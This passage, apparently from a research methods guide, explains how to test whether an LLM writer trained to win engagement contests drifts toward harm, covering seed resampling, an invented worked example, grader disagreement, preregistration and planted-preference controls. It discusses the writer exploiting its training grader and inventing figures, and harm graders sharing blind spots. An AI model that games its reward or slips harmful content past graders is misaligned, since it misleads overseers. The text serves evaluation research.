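2. Draw seeds with replacement for each author, and take all the runs that share a seed together.
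3. Recalculate β and γ, and repeat a few thousand times.

Keeping the verdicts together matters because an unusual article affects every grader at once. Han and Kim resampled their data jointly for all graders. Matching the runs by seed is easy in El and Zou's method because the author writes both posts before anyone picks a winner. The same pairs can then go to the OpenAI readers, the Google readers and the coin flip.

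Thousands of posts from one run can't substitute for repeated runs. Treating each post as an independent replicate is the mistake Makin and Orban de Xivry call inflating the units of analysis. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which repeated the same training with different seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice the error from having only 1,000 test items.

Three seeds are a bare minimum. If the bootstrap resamples seeds but not articles, a 95% interval from three seeds runs from the lowest result to the highest. All three results fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the median only about 75% of the time. *Commutator Memory* (2026) treats its three-seed intervals as merely descriptive for this reason. With six seeds, the full range misses the median only about 3% of the time.

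Comparing harm graders takes fewer seeds than comparing audiences. All the harm graders score the same posts, so an unlucky run tends to shift their rates together, and much of that shift cancels in γ.

### A worked example

In this invented experiment, three harm graders each evaluate 1,000 posts from the start of optimisation and 1,000 from the end. Grader A comes from the same family as the engagement grader, and B and C come from two other families.

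| Harm grader | Flags at start | Flags at end | Rise in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 4.0 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| B | 30 | 65 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 5.4 |
| C | 25 | 27 | 0.2 | −1.2 to 1.6 |

The average rise is about 2.6 points, which describes none of the graders well. A's rise exceeds C's by 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 if their verdicts are treated as independent. The true standard error is probably smaller because they graded the same posts. B's rise exceeds C's by 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance is unlikely to explain C's smaller rise. A's and B's rises differ by only half a point, so there is no sign that A's family relationship produced the rise.

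These intervals account only for random variation in the posts the author wrote. If variation between training runs were twice that size, as in the low-resource-language experiments, the standard error of A's rise would grow from 0.9 to about 2 points, and the rise would be barely distinguishable from noise. A's and C's results for this batch would still disagree.

C's result doesn't show that harm stayed flat either. Dubois and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter, then checking whether the whole interval lies inside that range. If the range were one point either way, C's interval would extend beyond it on both sides.

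C's rise is a twentieth of A's, so constant error rates could explain the split only if C could barely detect this kind of harm. Otherwise, either C began to miss more harm as the style changed, or A and B began to raise more false alarms. A two-to-one majority isn't enough to tell which happened, because graders from different families share many mistakes.

People can decide it by reading the disputed posts. Suppose the flags overlap like this:

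| Posts | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A or B but not by C | 23 | 60 |
| Flagged by C | 25 | 27 |
| Passed by all three | 952 | 913 |

The disputed posts in the top row account for 37 of the 39 extra flagged posts. Readers compare all 83 with their articles, in random order and without seeing the verdicts. If they find 18 of the 23 early posts and 48 of the 60 late ones harmful, those posts alone add 3 points to the harm rate, and C missed a real rise. If they find only 4 of the early posts and 8 of the late ones harmful, most of the rise measured by A and B came from false alarms.

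Reading the 52 posts that C flagged would show whether its flags are correct. Posts that all three graders passed still need a random audit at both ends, because all three may have missed the same harm.

### Common patterns and their likely causes

These readings assume several seeds and, except where stated, no rise in the coin-flip runs:

| Result | Most likely reading | Surviving alternative | Next check |
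|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises for all harm graders, with both audiences | Optimising for these audiences makes the author more harmful | All the graders mislabel the same new style | Human labels from both ends |
| Harm rises only for the harm grader from the training grader's family | That grader mislabels the new style | It alone recognises a new kind of harm | Read the posts that only it flags |
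| The engagement gain vanishes with another audience, but harm stays | The author exploited its training grader, and the harm is a real by-product | The audiences have different tastes, or the gain is too small to detect | Ask people to choose between early and late posts |
| Harm graders split, with no family pattern | At least one grader's errors changed with the style | One grader is blind to this harm throughout | Read the disputed posts from both ends |
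| Harm rises with one audience only | That audience rewards harmful posts, or a style that leads to them | Luck in training | More seeds, then a direct test of the difference |
| Harm rises equally in the coin-flip runs | Training itself changes the author | The graders changed between batches | Re-grade every batch together |
| No harm grader finds a rise | Any rise is small | The graders share a blind spot | Plant false figures in early and late posts |

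Several patterns can occur together. If harm rises by 3 points with OpenAI readers and by 1 point in the coin-flip runs, the audience's choices account for about 2 of the 3 points.

### Fixing the graders and the success rule in advance

Researchers who choose their graders after seeing the results can make almost any comparison look significant. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested many combinations of model and prompt on text-labelling tasks. In 94.4% of cases where no true difference existed, at least one combination produced a significant result. To prevent this, researchers can publicly register the graders, prompts and analysis beforehand, then report every registered combination.

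The registration also needs a rule for combining the graders. If a significant rise from any one of three graders counts as success, the chance of a false positive can reach 14%, compared with 5% for a single test. Requiring a significant rise from all three makes it more likely that a real rise will be missed. If each grader has an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, all three might do so only 51% of the time.

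Han and Kim's results are another reason not to require unanimity. Five graders re-judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. In 23 comparisons between chatbots where the human preference was clear, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched it 22 times, and both got the same one wrong. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict in only 14 comparisons and was right in 7. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's errors but left a verdict in only 8 of the 23. Han and Kim conclude that agreement can screen out an unreliable grader but can't replace human validation.

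A workable rule is to base the conclusion on one test, the average rise across all three harm graders and both audiences minus the rise in the coin-flip runs. If the interaction test then shows that the graders' results differ, the conclusion depends on human labels instead.

The plan should also cover what happens if a grader becomes unavailable or returns unusable answers. Han and Kim registered six graders but dropped one because they lacked a hosting account, after they had seen results from three others. They disclosed the change, but a replacement rule would have avoided it.

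Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter safeguard. Researchers register the whole procedure, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned their prompts to it. In two tasks with no true effect, 74% and 73% of misleading results failed to carry over to the next model. The 73% is close to what chance would produce, because that task counted any score of at least 53 out of 100 as misleading, and pure guessing falls short of that score about 69% of the time. The safeguard is still useful, since a fresh test should remove lucky noise and the average wait for a new model was only about two weeks. An engagement experiment could reserve one of its three harm-grader places for such a model.

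### Keeping the graders reproducible

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a grader as the combination of model version, prompt format, grading instructions, sampling settings, answer parser and the system that runs the model. Changing any of these creates a new grader, even if the model's name stays the same. In Han and Kim's study, Luna ran with its reasoning turned off while two other graders used some reasoning, so Luna's poor results may have come from either the model or the setting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, also calls for reporting any modifications to the grading model, whether it graded each answer more than once, and how well it agreed with people or with another grader.

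*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that even a fixed version of a grader can give different verdicts on different runs. Researchers should therefore grade early and late posts together in random order, and grade a sample twice to measure the variation.

Developers eventually retire their models, and a retired grader can't score anything new. Han and Kim published all their verdicts for this reason. An engagement experiment should also keep the articles, every post, including the losing ones, and the trained weights of the author models. A later grader can then re-score the posts, and the saved author models can write new ones. Any replacement grader has to score both the early and the late posts. Researchers can store a grader with downloadable weights, so choosing one such harm grader avoids part of the problem.

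### Showing that the controls can detect exploitation

A planted preference for posts that end with a question can test the harm graders as well as the engagement graders. Once the author has learned to end posts this way, the harm graders' rates should stay flat. If they rise, the graders are reacting to style.

Another run should plant a preference that does cause harm. In this run, whenever only one post in a pair contains a figure that isn't in the article, that post wins. Untrained Qwen writes such posts about 1.7% of the time, and one round of selection can at most roughly double that, to 3.3%. Three rounds could bring it to about 12.5%, if after each round the author invents figures as often as its training posts do. A program can count the invented figures directly. If a harm grader misses a rise that large, its flat curves in the other runs are no evidence that the author stayed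 honest.
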